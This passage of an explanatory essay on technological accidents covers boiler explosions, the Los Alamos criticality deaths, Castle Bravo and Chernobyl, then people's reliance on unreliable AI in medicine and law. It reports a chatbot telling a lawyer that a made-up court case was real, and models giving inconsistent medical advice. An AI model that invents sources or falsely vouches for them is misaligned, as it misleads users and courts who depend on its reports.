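Employers could encourage tampering too. After a locomotive boiler exploded at Brighton in 1853, the jury asked John Craven, who ran the railway's works, whether encouraging enginemen to save steam had led them to interfere with the valves. Igniting the Flame of Unity's *17th March 1853* adds that the jury was uneasy about how often the works had altered the engine since 1840.

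### The steamboat acts

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed a safety law the same year. It required boiler inspections twice a year but did not tell inspectors what to look for. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars per inspection, his only income from the work, so he had little reason to be strict. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

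The law of 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors now worked for a federal service. They licensed engineers and pilots and gave each boiler an annual hydrostatic test, filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Each boat also needed a sufficient water supply for its boilers, iron plate stamped with its quality, and a safety valve in a locked case. Langlois and colleagues give the legal pressure limit as 110 pounds per square inch, while Bernhardt gives 150 and says that boats on the rivers commonly ran at 175 to 200.

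Langlois and colleagues calculated explosion and death rates on the western rivers, which include the Mississippi and the Ohio. The table converts their yearly rates back into totals. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Explosions per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
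| 1831–1838 | 63 | 7.9 | 21 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 10.8 | 9 | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 578 | 28 |

Leveson was right that explosions became more frequent after the first law, in 1838. But travel grew so much that the explosion rate per mile more than halved. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the law once they allowed for the existing trend, because travel had been getting safer since the 1820s.

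They did find an effect from the second law, passed in 1852. Their main statistical model, which accounts for the trend, the age of the boats and crowding, implies that explosions per mile were about 65% lower after the law than they would otherwise have been. When they projected the earlier trend forwards, the actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it by 1860. The law seems to have sped up some improvement that would have come anyway. Leveson's statement that it "corrected the problems" is too strong, since nearly 600 people died in explosions over the next eight years.

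Even this more modest conclusion is uncertain, because the paper was a first draft and other changes came at about the same time as the law. Just before 1852 many boats acquired "doctor pumps", which kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was docked. Bernhardt also cites a 1993 thesis by David Denault, one of the paper's three contributors, for the view that nobody could show the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries.

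Officials also imposed a safety device that was itself immature. After 1852 the Treasury had hundreds of steamboats fitted with the Evans safety guard, an elaborate device based on a fusible alloy. It apparently did not work well, and engineers called it an "intolerable nuisance" that interfered with their control of the machinery. The engineers openly resisted it, and by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly dropped it.

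### Boilers on land and the figures for 1905

The law of 1852 did not cover locomotives, factories or sawmills. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water and that many were in the charge of men "utterly unfit for the work". Private inspection had just begun. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and it had a better incentive than the inspectors of 1838 because it lost money when one exploded. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, Hartford counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555.

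A British parliamentary committee recommended regular inspections in 1817, without result. Leveson says that Britain enforced high standards late in the nineteenth century and that explosions then fell dramatically. She supports this with the often-quoted comparison that boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. She cites no official record for either figure, and the surrounding passage relies on a 1966 article by the historian John Burke. The figures are best treated as unverified until someone checks them against British and American records from the time.

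The American figure is at least plausible, given the 259 deaths in 1880. But 1905 was an unusually bad year. *List of boiler explosions* records 58 deaths at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 66 on the warship USS *Bennington*. If the total includes both, two accidents account for almost a third of it. The United States also had about twice as many people as Britain. Adjusting for population reduces the ratio from 27 to about 14, and also leaving out the two disasters brings it down to about nine. A fair comparison would use the number of boilers in each country.

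A large difference between Britain and America probably remains. *A Safety Locomotive Boiler*, in Railway Wonders of the World, describes locomotive explosions as very rare in Britain and comparatively common in America, and credits British construction, maintenance and management. But figures for two countries in a single year cannot show that explosions had fallen in either, or that standards were the reason.

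The Brockton explosion caused a public outcry, and Massachusetts soon adopted boiler rules, but in December 1910 another boiler explosion killed 17 people at an ice company near Pittsfield, in the same state. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the first comprehensive code for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers. Some railway managers objected. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business denounced the code as "propaganda" for state control. Invention & Technology credits the code with a significant contribution to public safety. That is likely, but measuring the contribution would require accident figures from before and after 1914, adjusted for the number of boilers.

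### What made boilers safer?

The evidence is best for the western steamboats, where improvement began long before effective regulation. Langlois and colleagues attribute much of it to small advances by craftsmen, such as machining a shaft more exactly or making a boiler easier to clean. Wrought iron replaced cast iron in boiler ends, and around 1850 glass tubes that stayed clear in steam let engineers see the water level. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may ultimately have mattered more than its rules. That is hard to accept for the early years, when few people on the rivers knew of the Franklin Institute's findings, but more believable after 1849.

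Rules still seem to have made a difference in the 1850s. Langlois and colleagues mainly credit the hydrostatic test, which could reveal a weak boiler before it went back into service. Nobody can separate the test's effect from that of licensing engineers, because both began under the same law. Changes in ownership may also have helped. Between 1830 and 1860, the share of boats with one owner rose from 19% to 27%, while the share with five or more fell from 24% to 14%. A sole owner gains more from training and supervising the crew, but Langlois and colleagues did not test whether this reduced explosions.

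Insurers plausibly made boilers safer, but their effect is less well measured. Design World calls the insurer Hartford a driving force in boiler safety. However, American boiler deaths appear to have risen between 1880 and 1905, and without knowing how many boilers were in use, we can't tell whether individual boilers became safer. Inspectors could also miss defects. The Brockton boiler failed at a joint where two plates overlapped, and a crack in such a joint can be invisible from both sides until it goes all the way through the metal.

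### Leveson's parallel with software

Leveson thought that software engineering lagged behind computer hardware much as boilers had lagged behind engines. Companies were replacing proven mechanical interlocks with software, as AECL had done, and blaming operators for errors that poor design had made more likely. She recommended simple designs, safety devices based on tested knowledge, and minimum standards of competence rather than holding computers back, since Watt's opposition to high-pressure steam had only delayed it. Software is harder to make safe than a boiler in one respect. A boiler that withstands one and a half times its working pressure has some strength in reserve, but a program that handles one input correctly may still fail on the next.

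## What did nuclear technology show?

Nuclear physicists started with far more theory than boiler makers, who sold their machines for decades before anyone could explain why they burst. Before the first bomb test in 1945, physicists had even calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Even so, slips of the hand killed two of them within a year of the test. In 1954, a reaction that the designers had overlooked more than doubled the force of a hydrogen bomb, and in 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test.

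### How a chain reaction starts

When a neutron splits the nucleus of a plutonium atom, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape through the surface of the metal, and others may split further nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of new splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, and physicists call the metal *critical*. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows, and one split leads to an average of *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th generation. A larger piece of metal has a higher *k* because fewer neutrons escape. Surrounding the metal with a reflector, a material that bounces neutrons back, also raises *k*.

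In a plutonium core, one generation of neutrons lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. If no neutrons emerged late, a reaction with *k* at 1.001 would double in about 700 generations, or seven millionths of a second. People can control chain reactions only because a small share of the neutrons, well under 1%, do emerge late, some by many seconds. While the reaction depends on these late neutrons to keep going, it grows slowly enough for someone to stop it. If it can grow without them, it is *prompt critical*, and nobody can react in time.

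### Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, was building a reflector around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. He was working alone and late at night, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. He stacked 4.4-kilogram bricks of tungsten carbide by hand and watched the neutron counters to see how close the core was to criticality. As he held the last brick over the pile, he saw from the counters that adding it would make the core supercritical. As he withdrew his hand, the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the pile.

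In Reason's terms, Daghlian made a slip when he dropped the brick. He pushed it off and took the pile apart, but he had already received a dose of about 510 rem (a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body), and he died the following month. A guard in the building who had no part in the experiment received about 50 rem.

According to the notes to a podcast, *The Radioactive Story of Louis Slotin, Harry Daghlian, and the Demon Core*, a laboratory committee then required at least two people and two neutron monitors with audible alerts for such experiments, and staff began to look into remote control. A second person could have fetched help for Daghlian but would have been very unlikely to catch the brick he dropped.

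Louis Slotin had assembled the core of the first atomic device. The National Park Service's *Slotin Building* explains that he wanted to go back to teaching but had to stay and train his replacements because so few people had his experience. *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* (Zeilig, 2016) reports that he was instructing one of them, Alvin Graves, at 3:20 p.m. on 21 May 1946. He was using the core that had killed Daghlian, this time with a pair of beryllium half-shells as the reflector.

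Slotin held the upper shell with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of the shell touched the lower shell, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver, which kept a gap open for neutrons to escape. The screwdriver slipped and the shells closed. Slotin threw them apart by hand, probably within half a second. He received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven others in the room received between 37 and 360 rem, and all survived the immediate effects.

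Neutrons and gamma rays from the burst caused the damage. The burst released about as much energy as it takes to boil a cup of water, and it did not break the thin nickel coating on the core.

Los Alamos then ended hands-on experiments of this kind and switched to remote-controlled machines, as APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) recounts. According to The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016), the laboratory had accepted the danger during the war because people could change a hand-built assembly quickly. By May 1946 it no longer needed that speed.

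Despite remote control, the laboratory had seven more accidental bursts in experiments between 1951 and 1962, none of them fatal. One in February 1951 produced about thirty times as many fissions as Slotin's, but nobody received a dose. Hugh Paxton, who worked there in those years, recalled that the person at the controls during the first of these bursts exclaimed "a disaster!", although the operators were a quarter of a mile from the machine. In terms of the earlier model, experimenters still made errors (*u*), but the harm that followed an error (*b*) had fallen close to zero.

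### Sixty accidents

*A Review of Criticality Accidents*, by the American and Russian specialists McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), is the fullest collection of such cases. It describes 60 accidents, excluding those in large power reactors. Thirty-eight happened in experiments or research reactors, where people meant to approach criticality, and killed 12 people. The other 22 happened in plants that process uranium or plutonium, where nobody wanted a chain reaction. These killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs.

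All but one of the plant accidents involved material in a solution or slurry. Liquids easily end up in the wrong container. In a long, narrow vessel, much of the liquid is near the surface, so many neutrons escape, but the same liquid in a wide tank may go critical. Engineers call a vessel narrow enough to prevent this a "favourable geometry" vessel. Its shape works as an interlock because the operator can't override it.

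In December 1965, an operator at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and was mistakenly given the figure for batch 1826. He wrote down 0.32%, when the true figure was 44%. As a result, about 2.2 kilograms of uranium went into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms, setting off a chain reaction. It surged eleven times before an engineer stopped it by dropping in a ball of crumpled cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons. Nobody received a serious dose of radiation.

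Three years later at the same plant, workers found an unexpected layer of organic liquid in a tank. Earlier changes to the pipes had let it drift in from a research project. A supervisor had an operator draw off the layer through improvised hoses into a glass bottle and pour it into a 60-litre vessel. The rules prohibited both improvised equipment and vessels of that shape. The operator saw a flash and ran. The supervisor later tricked a radiation officer into leaving him alone, went back in and apparently tried to empty the vessel, which set off a larger burst of radiation. He died about a month later. The operator survived, but surgeons amputated both his legs and one hand.

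McLaughlin and colleagues found that none of the 22 plant accidents had a single cause and that equipment failure was at most a minor factor. They call the "human element" the dominant cause in all of them. Besides operators, this element includes supervisors, senior managers and regulators, and they found some responsibility at those levels in every case. They admit that drawing lessons was subjective, since records seldom include what an operator was thinking.

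Around 1960 there was about one plant accident a year in each of the United States and the Soviet Union. After the mid-1960s the frequency fell to roughly one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues credit better vessels, specialist staff and written standards. Nearly all Soviet process vessels had an unfavourable shape before the country's first accident, and by 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American accident to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. These counts are per year, not per tonne of material handled, so changes in production could explain part of the fall. It is still hard to attribute a tenfold drop to production alone when it came soon after so many plants changed their vessels.

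### Castle Bravo

Graves recovered and became scientific director of the task force that tested hydrogen bombs in the Pacific in 1954. The first test in the series, Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll on 1 March. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. (A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, two to three times the predicted yield.

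A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. Two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, fuse especially easily, but tritium is scarce and decays within years. The designers therefore used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium and relied on the explosion to make its own tritium. A neutron that hits lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, produces helium and tritium:

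⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

Only 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, and the designers expected it to contribute little. They assumed that a lithium-7 nucleus would simply absorb a neutron and become lithium-8. That takes nearly a second to decay, by which time the explosion is long over. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 apart:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

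This reaction also makes tritium, and it releases a neutron that can cause further reactions. Fusion produces many very fast neutrons, so the part of the fuel that was supposed to be inert reacted too. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* calls the result a "tritium bonus".

Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) estimates that about 665 island residents received excessive doses, and the task force had to evacuate the atolls of Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik. The fallout also exposed American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

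The unexpected yield, like the loss of the Comets, was due to technical immaturity alone. Nobody mishandled the device, and better training for the firing crew would have changed nothing. The islanders' exposure also depended on the wind and on the decision to fire while people were living within reach of the fallout. Although the planners could not have allowed for a reaction they had overlooked, they could have allowed for being wrong by a factor of three about a new kind of fuel, either by moving the islanders beforehand or by requiring a much wider safety margin for the weather.

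### The reactor at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. Water flowed past the fuel in metal tubes and boiled, and the steam drove turbines. Graphite blocks around the tubes slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Operators controlled the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core or pulling them out.

In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away. In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons with or without water. Water affected the reaction mainly by absorbing some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. More steam therefore strengthened the reaction, which produced more heat and then more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and say that such a reactor has a *positive void coefficient*.

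The effect depended on the state of the core. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives figures for a complete loss of water. This would have weakened the reaction in a core with fresh fuel, but in a core whose fuel had been in use for some time, it would have strengthened the reaction by four to five times the amount that makes a critical reactor prompt critical. The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative.

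The control rods also had a fault. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when the operator withdrew the rod. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite first pushed the water out of the lower part of the channel. Water absorbs neutrons, so the reaction near the bottom of the core briefly grew stronger. A full insertion took 18 seconds. If nearly all the rods were out, an emergency shutdown, or "scram", therefore began by strengthening the reaction in the lower part of the core.

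### The test

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were preparing to shut it down for maintenance. Before the shutdown, they wanted to test whether the turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down after a loss of electricity, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. At 2 p.m. they isolated the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required, but the reactor then kept running at half power for about 11 hours.

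At 00:28 on 26 April the power fell sharply to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1% of full power. The test was planned for 700 megawatts. After a fall in power, a reactor accumulates xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, so the operators could raise the power only by pulling out more and more control rods. They reached only 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

At such low power, the operators could not use the detectors inside the core, and those outside could not show where in the core the reaction was strongest. An operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying largely on experience and intuition. All eight main pumps were running, and the water entered the core almost at boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

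At 01:23 the staff cut off the steam to the turbine. The four pumps that the turbine was powering slowed down, so less water flowed and more of it turned to steam. An emergency shutdown followed, and the power surged. The structure around the core could withstand the rupture of two fuel channels at once, but many more burst. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tore the remaining channels apart.

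Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The association, which represents the industry, also reports about 5,000 later thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Estimates of other cancer deaths vary widely.

### Two verdicts on the operators

Four months later in Vienna, Soviet experts led by Valery Legasov attributed the accident to an unlikely series of rule violations by the staff. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, found this plausible and agreed a report with them, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for Western nuclear companies, which were trying to reassure the public, also endorsed the emphasis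 on human error. This explanation suited both the RBMK's designers and the operators of reactors elsewhere.

INSAG's members relied largely on what the Soviet experts told them, and they warned in 1986 that some details would probably prove wrong. INSAG-7, their 1992 revision, re-examined the charges.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
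| They disabled the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this, and did. It did not affect the accident, but 11 hours without the system showed a poor attitude to safety |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | They left one setting unchanged, but protection at a lower level still worked |
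| An operator's error let the power fall to 30 megawatts | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have failed |
| They ran all eight pumps at once | No document forbade it, though the flow through some pumps exceeded the limits |
| They left too few rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

The verdict changed as much because of physical analysis as because of the rule book. When researchers outside the Soviet Union modelled the accident in late 1986, some of them could not reproduce so violent a surge from steam alone, and they proposed that the effect of the rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged that effect in 1987. Two Soviet committees, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg and A. A. Abagyan, later supplied much of the remaining detail.

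The Shteynberg commission also found that staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had noticed the rods' effect in 1983, three years before the accident. The RBMK's chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised to correct it, but he changed nothing. His organisation also announced limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never imposed them. Apparently people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had been another warning, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. Unlike AECL's engineers, who had failed to reproduce the Therac-25's fault, the RBMK's designers had a correct description of theirs.

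The rule about the number of rods best shows how little information the operators had. It required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. The operators broke it, but they had no way of knowing how important it was. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that steam would have a much stronger effect with fewer rods. They also could not easily check the number. The equipment that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements, and became unreliable during the test.

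INSAG still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged", and it criticized the test itself most harshly. The staff could not reach the planned power and knew that the reactor was in a very different state from the one the plan assumed. They should have stopped, but they changed the plan on the spot without approval. They had also pulled almost all the control rods so far out that a quick shutdown would have been impossible even with faultless rods. INSAG thought that any responsible operator should have known to avoid that.

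Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed INSAG-7 in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995). He rejected the claim that the high flow through the pumps had brought the incoming water close to boiling, and said he had told the IAEA so in 1987. Dyatlov had served three years of a ten-year prison sentence for his part in the accident, so he had a strong interest in clearing the staff, but he was also in a position to know how the plant behaved. INSAG conceded that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, and argued that it hardly matters, because several weaknesses of the reactor could each have led to much the same accident.

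Chernobyl was a combined failure. If the crew had run the test at the planned power with enough rods in the core, it would probably have ended in an ordinary shutdown. The same bad decisions would not have caused a runaway reaction in a reactor with a negative void coefficient. But the design was easier to correct than the crew's behaviour. After the accident, engineers fitted extra absorbers, changed the fuel, made the scram faster, displayed the rod margin in the control room and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. Most of these changes would protect a reactor even if its crew were as determined to finish a test as the one in 1986. Although INSAG-1 emphasized the staff's role, it had already recommended designs that could withstand operators' errors and violations.

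### Was Slotin's death a user error?

Slotin knew much more about his danger than the operators at Chernobyl did about theirs. The same core had killed Daghlian nine months before, and according to The New Yorker, the physicist Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he continued. Because he knew the risk, his death can look like the clearest case of user error.

Fermi could have expected an accident even if he thought Slotin was skilled. Suppose an expert has a 1% chance of slipping each time he performs such an experiment. Over 100 experiments, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Skill can lower the 1% but can't eliminate it, and with Slotin's method one slip was enough to cause a fatal accident.

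He may have had a safer way to work. The remote-controlled machines did not yet exist, but according to the website Damn Interesting, he preferred the screwdriver and strongly distrusted automated safety systems. This popular account is weak evidence, but if it is right, the method was partly his own choice. Even simple equipment might have helped. If the upper shell had been fixed to a stand and the lower one raised from beneath, a slip would have widened the gap between them. He was also giving a demonstration, and he could presumably have done much of it with a dummy core.

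Slotin's slip was unintentional, but he probably had no established correct use to depart from. The rules reported after Daghlian's death covered the number of people and monitors, not how to hold a reflector. Eight people were in the room with Slotin, more than the rules required, so more people were exposed. His death, like Daghlian's, is therefore better described as a combined failure. The physics was mature enough, since the core behaved as theory predicted, but the laboratory had neither an interlock nor a safe procedure. It stopped the hand work after Slotin's death, but could have done so after Daghlian's.

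An accident at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov in June 1997 comes closer to pure user error. An experienced researcher was rebuilding an assembly from 1972 and copied the outer diameter of its copper reflector from the old logbook as 265 millimetres instead of 205. He broke the safety rules by working alone and not completing the paperwork. The laboratory had a machine that could bring the two halves of an assembly together by remote control, from behind about three metres of concrete, but people still built each half by hand. As he was putting a copper shell in place, it dropped onto the uranium core, and he died within three days. A second person checking his figures might have noticed the wrong diameter in time.

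## What happens when people rely on AI that is not yet reliable?

At Sarov, a second person might have caught the wrong diameter in the researcher's notes. Many AI products depend on a similar check. The system suggests a diagnosis, drafts a legal argument or steers a car, and the user has to notice when it goes wrong. Evidence from medicine, the courts and the road shows that people often fail to notice, though not always because they trust the system too much. In an experiment on medical chatbots, many people saw the right answer on the screen but left it out of the answer they gave.

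### Patients and chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

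Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

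The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
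|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition a little under half the time, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses to that question were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

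On average, the models in the table named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

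An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Some failures came from the models rather than the users. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another model recommended calling a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency number, though all the participants lived in the UK.

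Patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, and nobody had established a correct way to describe an illness to a chatbot. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. In a 1975 study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), doctors read the referral letter and questioned each new patient, and the diagnosis they reached at that point agreed with the one finally accepted in 66 of 80 cases. Most of the lost information in the Oxford study is therefore better described as a combined failure than as a user's mistake, because the participant didn't volunteer the fact and the model either failed to ask for it or misread what it got.

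The study is limited because its participants were role-playing, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or may panic. Most of the conditions were also common. Even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong course of action, since the models alone chose correctly only 56% of the time.

The models are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and 2026 models. The most similar tests did not involve human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave medical cases to GPT-5.2 and to recent Claude and Gemini models, both as exam questions and as messages like those a patient might write. It concluded that some of the failures such tests measure come from the test's format. But *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) found that even strong models still miss needed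 care, recommend unnecessary care, and change their advice when the patient's wording varies in medically unimportant ways. The last of these failures resembles what happened to the two participants with the same headache.

Tests in which an AI model plays the patient can't show whether people now do better with chatbots. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with a second AI model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, nearly twice the human rate. Their scores on the different scenarios were also unrelated to those of real people.

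### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors should be better than patients at recognising bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

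| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures show how strongly a suggestion can influence a trained reader. They don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work, because a product that erred in 12 cases out of 40 would probably not stay in use for long.

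The evidence on language models is newer and weaker. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised experiment with radiologists at two levels of training, who judged breast cases. More training appeared to protect them strongly against being misled, but the experiment included only about 20 residents and used written descriptions of the cases instead of real images.

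In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed blood diseases and then tried again after seeing a model's answer. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. They also tended to rate such answers as neutral or poor. Some of them apparently sensed that the answer was weak but could not put a better one in its place. (The estimates are so imprecise, with one confidence interval running from about 6 to more than 5,800, that only the direction of the effect means much.)

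These errors happened only when the AI made a bad suggestion and a doctor accepted it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals found that they were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Correct advice raised their chance of a right decision about tenfold. A hospital that told its doctors to ignore the AI would therefore also lose the large benefit of correct advice.

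### Invented court cases

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a strict pattern: the names of two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many thousands of citations can fill in every part of this pattern plausibly, but nothing in the process requires the result to match a real decision. If the case is famous, the most likely words are also the correct ones. But lawyers most want to find a precedent when the point of law is obscure, and there may be no suitable one. The model may then cite a nonexistent case that would have suited perfectly.

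Some legal research tools try to prevent this by first searching a database of real decisions and having the model write from the results. They reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the model can still misdescribe what the search returned. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this type.

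Some early users didn't know that they needed to check the AI's output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, a lawyer explained that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. He had asked it whether one of the cases it had given him was real, and it had answered that it was. By 2026 it was much harder to plead ignorance. A judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

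Lawyers who know the risk probably skip the check because reading every case would take up much of the time the tool saves. An invented citation also looks exactly like a real one. If the last twenty were genuine, looking up the next one seems as pointless as measuring another good part did to the press operator. These explanations are conjecture, because a court can more easily establish that a lawyer did not check than why.

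The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 206 cases when NPR (2025) reported on it in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog.

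This tenfold rise in fifteen months doesn't mean that each filing has become riskier, because far more people now use AI to write court papers, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. The database also covers people without a lawyer. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were many more cases than he had found.

Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who cite invented cases lose their credibility but sometimes still win because their argument was right. The judge who imposed the $1,000 fine also granted part of the motion. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, warned in January 2026 that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote.

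In these incidents, the system invents a court case and the lawyer cites it in a filing without reading it. This is closer to user error in the strict sense than anything in the Oxford study, because lawyers had a duty to read the cases they cite long before chatbots existed, and looking up a citation takes a minute or two. It is still a combined failure, because a careless lawyer using an ordinary database would have cited a case that exists. A court or law firm could also install an interlock by having software look up every citation before a document goes out. This would stop invented cases but not real ones that the model has misdescribed.

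### Tesla's Autopilot

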